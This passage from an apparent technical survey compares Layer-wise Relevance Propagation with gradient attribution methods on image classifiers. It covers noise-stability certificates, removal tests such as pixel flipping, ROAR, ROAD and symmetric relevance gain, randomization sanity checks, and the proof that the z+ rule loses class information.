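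This is good evidence for LRP on large networks, and it is better controlled than the noise test on CIFAR-10. The test applied the same noise and the same vote to every method, so LRP's performance can't be due only to smoothing that the others lacked. But the vote comes after the ranking. The 12 methods didn't include SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients first, so their noise can cancel before any pixel gets a label.

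The certificate covers the result of the vote, which takes many attributions to compute, not the single-pass heatmap that makes LRP attractive. The perturbations it protects against can also be tiny. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, for example, the radius is about 0.1, measured as the total length of the change. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that is less than a tenth of one brightness step per value.

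Binder and colleagues studied what happens when someone averages LRP heatmaps over many altered copies of an image, as researchers in medical imaging often do. The average of $m$ heatmaps approaches its long-run value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is no faster than for gradients. The difference lies in the constant in front. For gradients it grows with the size of the network's weights, while for the α–β rules it doesn't depend on the weights at all. Under z+ every score lies between 0 and 1 if the output's relevance is set to 1, and the number of copies that guarantees an error of at most $t$ for a given pixel, with probability $1-\delta$, is

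$$m=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

These worst-case guarantees are too loose to use for single pixels. On a 224 × 224 image the average pixel scores about 0.00002, and guaranteeing an error no larger than that with 95% probability would take more than four billion copies. For the α–β rules with negative contributions, the constant also grows exponentially with depth. At α = 2 and 16 layers, the bound on the range of scores exceeds three billion. Real networks behave far better. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* reports that a rule of this kind inflated the total absolute relevance on ConvNeXt-Tiny to 21 times the output, which still leaves a lot of positive and negative relevance to cancel.

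### Why a stable attribution may still be wrong

A heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable. It would have a correlation of 1 under any noise, earn a certificate for every pixel and resist every attack on the input, and it would contain no information about the network. Stability tests measure how much an attribution changes, so they reward a method for ignoring the network as much as for describing it accurately. (This is why Anani and colleagues scored localization and faithfulness as well.)

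Network B is a less extreme case. For any positive inputs, the z+ rule gives $x_2$ a score of $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, which varies smoothly with both features, so noise hardly changes it. The score is still wrong for all of these inputs, because $x_2$ never affects the output.

An unstable attribution can also be correct. When $x_2$ passes 2 in the small network, the slope of the output with respect to $x_2$ jumps from 0 to 1. A method meant to report slopes should jump too, and one that changes gradually misreports the slope on at least one side of 2. The jump counts against the gradient only if the user wanted to know something other than the slope.

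The worry has a concrete basis for LRP, whose stability and possible insensitivity have a common source. Binder and colleagues present the α–β rules' independence from the size of the weights as a form of robustness, and they also use it to explain why LRP heatmaps change so little when random weights replace a network's trained ones. Under z+, the heatmaps for two different classes can rank the pixels almost identically. Noise tests can't distinguish a method that filters out irrelevant fluctuations from one that filters out what the network has learned. Telling them apart requires a test that changes the network, or the features it relies on, by a known amount, so that the attribution should change too.

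## Removal tests on image classifiers

If an attribution is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should damage the network's output more than deleting other features. Rerunning the network tests this without anyone having to judge whether the heatmap looks right. Much of the experimental evidence for LRP over gradient methods comes from such tests.

### Pixel flipping

The standard removal test on images, pixel flipping, goes like this:

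1. Compute an attribution for the image and sort the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first pixel with something meant to carry no information, such as grey, random noise or a guess based on the neighbouring pixels.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record its output for the original class.
4. Move on to the next pixel, keeping the earlier replacements, until a chosen share of the image is gone.
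5. Average the resulting curves over many images.

A steep early drop means that the pixels at the top of the ranking mattered to the network. To get a single number, write $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ for the total number of replacements. The area over the curve is then

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big\rangle$$

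where the angle brackets stand for the average over images. Higher is better. Many papers report the area under the curve instead, for which lower is better.

The test can also remove the least relevant pixels first. If the attribution is good, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. This order checks whether the top pixels are enough without the rest, while the original order checks whether the output depends on them. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, so some studies subtract one area from the other.

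In the small network from the first section, setting $x_1$ to zero and then $x_2$ takes the output from 3 to 1 to 0, for an AOPC of 1.67. The reverse order gives outputs of 3, 3 and 0, for an AOPC of 1. Every method in that section's table ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, but some give $x_2$ a score of 0 and others a score of 1. Pixel flipping rates them all the same because it uses only the order of the scores.

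### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that does use the size. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the fall in output when all of them become zero:

$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i=f(x)-f\big(x_{[S=0]}\big)$$

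No attribution can satisfy this condition for every $n$ in the small network, because $n=1$ requires scores of 2 and 0, while $n=2$ requires scores that add up to 3. Ancona and colleagues proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the five methods they studied (Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and occlusion) can satisfy it for every $n$.

They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each $n$, up to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features per input and computed the correlation between each set's summed scores and the actual fall in output when that set was removed. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset, using networks for handwritten digits, small photographs, ImageNet and film reviews.

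Occlusion did best for small sets of features and got steadily worse as the sets grew, while the other methods better captured the joint effect of many features. LRP-ε gave the same results as Gradient×Input on ReLU networks, where the two are mathematically equivalent. It failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations because these give a nonzero output for zero input, so the ratio of output to input can become very large. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet network, all the methods except occlusion were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

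These results don't support the claim that LRP beats gradient methods, but they don't refute it either, because LRP-ε was the only LRP rule tested. Ancona and colleagues left out deep Taylor decomposition, the source of the z+ rule, because it can't represent negative evidence.

Which method does better can also depend on how many pixels the test removes. In the same paper's pixel-flipping curve for a handwritten zero, removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion lowered the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 removals. Integrated Gradients had given high scores to the empty middle of the zero, where pixels matter little individually but a lot together.

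### LRP against the plain gradient

The removal test behind the early claims for LRP comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015; published in a journal in 2017). The test used two existing networks, one trained on ImageNet objects and one on scenes from MIT Places. The test images were 5,040 photographs each from ILSVRC2012 (the ImageNet competition set), MIT Places, and SUN397, another collection of scenes.

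The researchers divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced them with random colours, most relevant first. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the procedure ten times to average out the effect of the random colours. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the pixels, came second. Sensitivity analysis came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than a random order.

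Sensitivity analysis here means the plain gradient, with each pixel's three colour channels combined into one unsigned number. It is a weak baseline for this purpose, and Samek, Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it "targets a slightly different problem". They suggest that it failed on SUN397 because the network was trained on MIT Places and its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar photographs.

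The study ran LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, and it did slightly better than an α–β rule. LRP-ε with a small ε nearly matches Gradient×Input on ReLU networks, so one of the LRP variants tested was probably close to a gradient method that the study had left out. The result is good evidence against the plain gradient but weak evidence about gradient methods in general.

### Integrated Gradients and the intact dog

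In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues compared LRP with a stronger gradient method, Integrated Gradients, and with occlusion on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They filled in each removed pixel from its surroundings to avoid obvious artefacts. All three methods did much better than removing pixels in random order. Integrated Gradients lowered the classifier's score by far the fastest at first but then stalled, whereas LRP and occlusion removed the evidence steadily until none was left.

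Removal scores depend on the network as well as on the attribution. In the 2015 study, for example, AOPC rose along with accuracy as a network was trained on CIFAR-10. This is another reason why LRP's better result on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, discussed in the first section, is hard to interpret.

Integrated Gradients produced the fastest early drop in score, which by the review's own rule would make it the most faithful method in that phase. But after 10% of the pixels had changed, a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog had lost most of its score and still looked almost untouched. Samek and colleagues concluded that Integrated Gradients had in effect built an adversarial example, by picking the pixels to which the network is most sensitive without finding the whole pattern the network relies on.

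The dog's intact appearance probably doesn't count against Integrated Gradients. Removing the pixels it picked made the network's score collapse, so those pixels mattered to the network. The test was meant to avoid judging explanations by how plausible they look to people, and treating the intact appearance as a failure brings that judgment back. Scattered damage alone can't explain the collapse, because removing the same number of randomly chosen pixels lowered the score much less.

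A better objection is that the drop may come from what the replacements added. In an adversarial example, many small changes push the network in a direction it is sensitive to, and the original evidence may still be present but outweighed. Integrated Gradients would then have found the pixels where changes lower the score most, which need not be the ones that produced it. The review used only one filling, and replacing the same pixels with several different ones would help settle this. If the drop came from lost evidence, it should be about the same for every filling, but if one filling happened to create a harmful pattern, the others should lower the score less.

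The stall is stronger evidence against Integrated Gradients, because once the first pixels were gone, the rest of its ranking was poor at finding the evidence left in the image. The early drop makes Integrated Gradients the better guide to which few pixels could overturn a decision, but this test favours LRP and occlusion for finding everywhere the evidence lies.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports a broader comparison that includes Gradient×Input. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, LRP beat both Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients on two versions of VGG-16 and on NFNet-F0, a newer convolutional network. Compared with sampled Shapley values, LRP was slightly worse on one VGG-16, about equal on the other and better on NFNet-F0. The researchers chose LRP's γ parameter for NFNet-F0 by trying five values in this same test, so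 tuning may partly explain LRP's result on that network.

### Images unlike the training data

All these results share the weakness that removing pixels can lower accuracy because the network has never seen such images, even if little useful information is lost. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with random removal. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, and the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

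A pixel-flipping curve can therefore fall steeply because the altered image is unfamiliar to the classifier as well as because evidence was lost. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the drop to isolated pixels, which stand out from their surroundings in ways that are rare in natural photographs. This probably helps methods whose top pixels are scattered across the image, as those of gradient methods tend to be, and may explain some of Integrated Gradients' early lead.

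### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks.

Hooker et al. first tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell fairly quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked reasonably good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

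The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on three large image datasets, with five networks trained for every setting. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

ROAR did not test LRP, so its results can't change how LRP ranks against gradient methods. However, they undermine the assumption that an attribution is good if it beats a random order in pixel flipping, because the three basic methods beat a random order only when the model was not retrained.

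ROAR also tests a retrained network rather than the one the attribution describes. For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, a faithful attribution ranks the tag first, so ROAR deletes it. The new network then learns to recognise the horse, accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful attribution gets a bad score. To deal with redundant information, Hooker and colleagues recommend removing pixels in stages, so that accuracy eventually falls when the last copy of the information disappears. This shows what information the data contain, but the original network may have used only one of the copies.

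### Hiding the shape of the removed region

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good attribution marks the object. After removal, each image has a grey patch where the object was, and a retrained network can infer the answer from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good attribution a poor score.

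To express this in general, let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, and let $I$ denote the information that two quantities share. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\,|\,M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels some of the second, but it is zero if the modified image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it does when they are all the same grey.

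The masks leaked a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With one method's masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the missing pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together.

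When removed pixels were filled with a fixed value, the rankings of eight attribution methods under the two removal orders had a correlation of about zero. ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Because results with and without retraining now largely agreed, evaluators can skip retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

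When the most relevant pixels were removed first, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image moved from worst to best of four related methods. Ordinary SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR may therefore be due more to the masks than to SmoothGrad itself. All eight methods tested were versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so LRP's ranking again remains untested.

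*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026) reports that ROAD, like ROAR, favours blurry attributions. This would tend to help methods with smooth heatmaps, the opposite of the bias from isolated pixels in ordinary pixel flipping. A ROAD test of LRP should therefore include a blurred copy of each gradient heatmap, to measure how much of any lead for LRP could come from blurring alone.

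### Fine-tuning on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network on images with randomly chosen pixels removed, up to a fixed share of each image. This adapts the network to missing pixels without using any attribution, so the masks can't leak the class. The test then removes a random subset of the top-ranked pixels, never exceeding that share. If the share is 10% and the attribution marks 40% of the image as important, the test removes at most a quarter of the marked pixels at a time.

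Zheng and colleagues checked F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random error to an attribution method, which produced versions whose correct ranking they knew in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier removal tests did on images, text and time series. The ordinary removal test sometimes rated random attributions above ones that matched the known answer.

F-Fidelity is a promising way to compare LRP with gradient methods, but this validation doesn't show which is better. A test that distinguishes an attribution from a noisier copy of itself might still favour one family of methods over another, for instance because of how each spreads its scores.

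### How the filling changes the winner

The study that bears most directly on the ranking is Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They ran pixel flipping in 40 ways on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fillings, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most relevant patches went first and 23 when the least relevant went first. Four of the cases show how LRP's position changes:

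| Filling for removed patches | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of a random training image | most relevant | Integrated Gradients | LRP | plain gradient |
| Pieces of a random training image | least relevant | LRP | plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Realistic filling from a diffusion model | most relevant | LRP | plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
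| Realistic filling from a diffusion model | least relevant | Integrated Gradients | LRP | plain gradient |

LRP outperforms the plain gradient in every test, which is consistent with the 2015 result. It does better than Integrated Gradients in two tests and worse in two, so a researcher could make either method look better by choosing the set-up.

Blücher and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by how well the network copes with each filling. Let $B$ be the area under the curve for a random order, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the most relevant patches go first, the best possible improvement on random is $B$, since the curve can't fall below zero. When the least relevant go first, it is $1-B$. A confusing filling makes $B$ small and leaves little room for good methods to stand out in the first order, while a realistic filling leaves little room in the second. Subtracting one area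 from the other removes $B$ altogether:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}}-B)+(B-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}})=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}}$$

With this score, the symmetric relevance gain, the 40 set-ups gave only seven rankings, which differed mainly among the lower-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups fell from more than 0.011 to 0.0005. For ResNet-50 and 25 patches per image, the scores were as follows, with zero for a random attribution:

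| Method | SRG | With absolute values | Averaged over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.47 | – | – |
| LRP | 0.35 | – | – |
| Occlusion of one patch at a time | 0.33 | – | – |
| Plain gradient (absolute values) | – | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.05 | 0.19 | – |

This is the best removal evidence for LRP on a convolutional network. The test uses both removal orders, and its result is fairly stable across fillings. LRP scores better than every gradient method tested, but its lead is 0.30 over ordinary Gradient×Input and only 0.05 over a form of SmoothGrad that averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image.

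Much of LRP's lead over Gradient×Input also comes from how the test combines pixel scores. The test averages the scores within each patch, and with 25 patches per image, each patch holds about 2,000 pixels, so positive and negative scores largely cancel. Taking absolute values first raises Gradient×Input from 0.05 to 0.19, a larger gain than LRP's entire lead over Integrated Gradients. This cancellation has less effect on LRP rules that favour positive contributions. Some of LRP's advantage may therefore come from the averaging, and smaller patches or a different way of combining scores could shrink it.

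Shapley values and occlusion have their own advantage in this test because they also work by removing patches. Blücher and colleagues checked for this by computing Shapley values with the removed patches filled differently from those in the test. The score fell from 0.47 to 0.40, still above LRP's.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies confirm that the filling matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine fillings on a ResNet-50 variant and a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. On both networks, rankings from deletion depended too heavily on the filling to be reliable. The reverse procedure, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels. It was more stable, though less so on the transformer.

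Anani and colleagues ran a deletion test on ResNet-18 using their certified attributions, the noise-resistant heatmaps described in the previous section. LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop in confidence after the first step, and Grad-CAM caused the smallest. When the attributions were computed at the network's final layer instead, most methods changed the predicted class after a single step, including some that located the relevant objects poorly. Anani and colleagues attribute these strong results to an artefact, grid-like patterns in the heatmaps that disrupt the network when deleted but don't mark anything relevant.

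LRP did less well on vision transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches of each image one at a time, in both orders, and subtracted the areas as in the symmetric relevance gain. AGCAM, which combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and BiCAM, the paper's own method, both beat LRP on all three collections.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
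| Attention Rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

The comparison between LRP and AGCAM is the more informative one because the paper was promoting neither method. AGCAM's lead is small, between 0.016 and 0.029, and might reverse if the removed patches were filled with something other than zeros. Still, LRP shows no advantage here over AGCAM, which uses gradients.

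Other recent papers each report a win for the method they introduce. *DAVE* (2026) builds an attribution from parts of a vision transformer's gradient and reports better deletion curves than Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two versions of LRP adapted to transformers. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that its propagation method led the runner-up on ImageNet by 2.3% with black filling, 4.7% with the average colour and 12.5% with random values, so the choice of filling changed the margin by a factor of five. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) improves on Integrated Gradients in deletion, ROAR and ROAD tests. Tests of LRP usually compare it with the original 2017 version of Integrated Gradients, which therefore no longer represents the best gradient methods.

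*MambaLIFT* (2026) shows how to make such a comparison more trustworthy. It compares two propagation methods on VMamba, a vision network that processes patches in sequence without attention. The researchers chose all settings on separate images and named the average colour as their main filling in advance. They then ran both removal orders on 1,000 new images and repeated the test with a blurred filling. Under the main filling, the MambaLIFT method, which compares the image with a reference input, beat the version of LRP for such networks. The study doesn't compare either method with a gradient method, but the same procedure would work for that.

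*HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 existing methods on ten architectures and found that the popular Faithfulness Correlation, a close relative of the Sensitivity-n test, could not distinguish between them on modern vision transformers. It also reports that classic LRP would not run on any of the modern networks. Transformers that shrink the image in stages needed rules for the shrinking steps as well as for attention. With only the attention rules, relevance vanished on four of five such networks and more than tripled on the fifth.

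## Randomization tests and the dispute over them

Unlike removal tests, which alter the image, randomization tests alter the network. The experimenter replaces some of the network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the heatmap for the same image. Random weights erase what the network learned, so an attribution that describes the network should change.

### The original test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued for such tests by comparing heatmaps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so its output can't explain anything about the network, even when the lines closely follow the object.

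Their main test works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap for the same image again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain. On Inception v3 this took 17 stages.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original one.

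Their measures included rank correlation, computed on both signed and absolute scores, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 for identical images and values near 0 for unrelated ones. In a second test they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

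The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero even on a network that was trained on shuffled labels and had learned nothing general about digits.

For Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when signs were included, but stayed high for absolute values. A person could still make out the bird in the test photograph after several stages of randomization, because both methods multiply the gradient by the input. A black pixel has the value zero and scores zero under any weights, so on handwritten digits even a random gradient produces a picture of the digit. *A Simple Saliency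 Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same effect for VGG-19, where Gradient×Input showed the bird whichever layer was randomized.

Convolution can also produce outlines in a heatmap without any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. Inside a uniform region, every pixel is surrounded by the same pattern of active ReLUs, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge appear in the heatmap. This happens even with the plain gradient, so a visible outline is poor evidence that a method's heatmap reflects anything the network learned.

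The study did not test any LRP rule. Its results for Gradient×Input also apply to LRP-0 on ReLU networks without biases, because the two methods are identical there, but they don't show how the LRP rules that favour positive contributions would perform.

### How the z+ rule loses the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the test on those rules and explained the result mathematically. Under the z+ rule, the relevance of one layer is a matrix times the relevance of the layer above:

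$$R^{(l)}=Z_l^+R^{(l+1)},\qquad \big(Z_l^+\big)_{jk}=\frac{a_jw_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_iw_{ik}^+}$$

The heatmap is therefore a long product of matrices applied to a starting vector that encodes the class the user chose. None of the matrices has a negative entry, because the rule discards negative contributions.

For a small example, suppose each layer has two groups of neurons, and every neuron passes 70% of its relevance to its own group in the layer below and 30% to the other group:

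$$Z^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Let the class "cat" start with all its relevance in the first group and the class "dog" with all of it in the second.

| Layers passed | Cat | Dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.40 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.064 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.010 |

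Every layer multiplies the difference by 0.4, so after five layers about 1% of it remains. The relevance still adds up to 1 at every layer, so conservation holds even as the information about the class disappears.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Multiplying by a non-negative matrix replaces each column of the product so far with a weighted sum of the old columns, using only non-negative weights. The new columns therefore lie inside the cone that the old ones span, and the cone keeps shrinking until all the columns point the same way. A matrix whose columns all point the same way has rank 1, and it sends every starting vector to the same direction:

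$$C=c\,\gamma^T\quad\Rightarrow\quad Cv=(\gamma^Tv)\,c$$

The choice of class then affects only the number $\gamma^Tv$, which scales the whole heatmap and has no visible effect once software normalizes the colours. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each neuron passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood. With 1 × 1 filters, the convergence stays local. The mix of channels at each location becomes fixed, but the amount of relevance each location gets can still depend on the layers above.

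The theorem is about infinitely long matrix products, so how fast real networks converge has to be measured. In simulations with random non-negative matrices, the convergence was exponential.

### Which rules failed

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images to test VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They made three kinds of comparison.

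The simplest test left the network intact and compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for rules that converge and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

They also repeated the test of Adebayo and colleagues. On VGG-16 the converging rules kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. Sometimes the random weights flipped the sign of an entire z+ heatmap, so the researchers compared the inverted heatmap as well and used the higher similarity. (They also found a bug in the earlier study's code that had kept Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps identical for early layers. Without the bug the method still failed for later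 ones.)

The third comparison measured convergence directly by replacing the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagating both down, and computing the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. Every modified rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on some network. For z+ on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1, so the problem does not require a very deep network.

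The α–β rules with β above zero subtract some negative relevance, which slows the convergence. In the example with two groups, suppose each neuron's negative contributions come equally from both groups below. The negative part then cancels out of the difference between cat and dog, and each layer multiplies that difference by 0.4α. With α = 2 the factor is 0.8, so the difference still shrinks, and with α = 5 it is 2, so the difference grows. The experiments showed the same trend less clearly. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 converged. With α = 5, β = 4 the convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the heatmaps were noisier.

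Experienced users would object to applying z+ to every layer, so Sixt and colleagues also tested a mixture close to what LRP's developers recommend, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an α–β rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the mixture's heatmap, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the details inside each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not prevent the convergence. That network has only one fully connected layer, so the α–β rule applies to nearly every layer, and its last feature maps measure only 7 × 7, small enough for a few 3 × 3 filters to mix all locations.

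Like the gradient, LRP-0 doesn't converge to a single direction, because its matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT doesn't converge either, even though it keeps positive and negative relevance in separate streams, because its rule for linear layers lets the streams mix. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing and left the rest of DeepLIFT unchanged, the altered method converged, as predicted. This is the best evidence that the missing negative relevance causes the failure.

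Attempts to restore the heatmap's dependence on the class don't solve this problem. Contrastive LRP, for example, computes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, and subtracts them. In the two-group example, the subtraction recovers the 1% that remained after five layers and magnifies it. The resulting heatmap differs by class again, but it contains only what remained after the convergence.

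### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, accepted in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, but they objected to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change.

Their first argument concerns noise. For two patches A and B with the same mean, SSIM reduces to

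$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. (If the means differ, there is a second factor, which depends only on the means.) As long as the covariance isn't negative, the lowest value comes at zero covariance. Random noise that has nothing to do with the image or the network therefore gets the best possible score. Rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness.

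Noise can make a heatmap score well on a randomization test. Suppose a heatmap consists of a fixed pattern that ignores the weights, plus noise that changes whenever the weights do. If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern and the means are equal, the SSIM between the heatmaps before and after randomization is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. That looks like a clear pass, although only the noise has changed. Gradients shatter in deep networks, so this kind of noise may explain part of the good scores of gradient methods.

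The second argument is that even a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the weights in a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the output respond to it, so the heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after. In a demonstration on VGG-16 with all weights above layer 12 randomized, LRP heatmaps kept the outline of a fish and stayed blank on uniform surfaces such as grass.

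Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large sets of inputs, and every input in one set is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the contributions of the strong set add up to something positive, the chance that the weak set adds up to more is at most

$$\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(10)\approx 3\%$$

Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The part of the LRP heatmap that came through the skip connection barely changed, which is correct because the network had barely changed either. However, they randomized only one layer in this example, while the original test randomizes everything from the top down, including the final layer that turns features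 into classes.

Their third argument is an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded the fall in the network's output. Several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues concluded that the randomization test can show whether the weights affect a heatmap at all but can't rank the methods that pass.

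### Guided Backpropagation as a control

The occlusion result is a weaker defence of LRP because Guided Backpropagation also beat the gradient methods in the same test. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) had already shown that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image.

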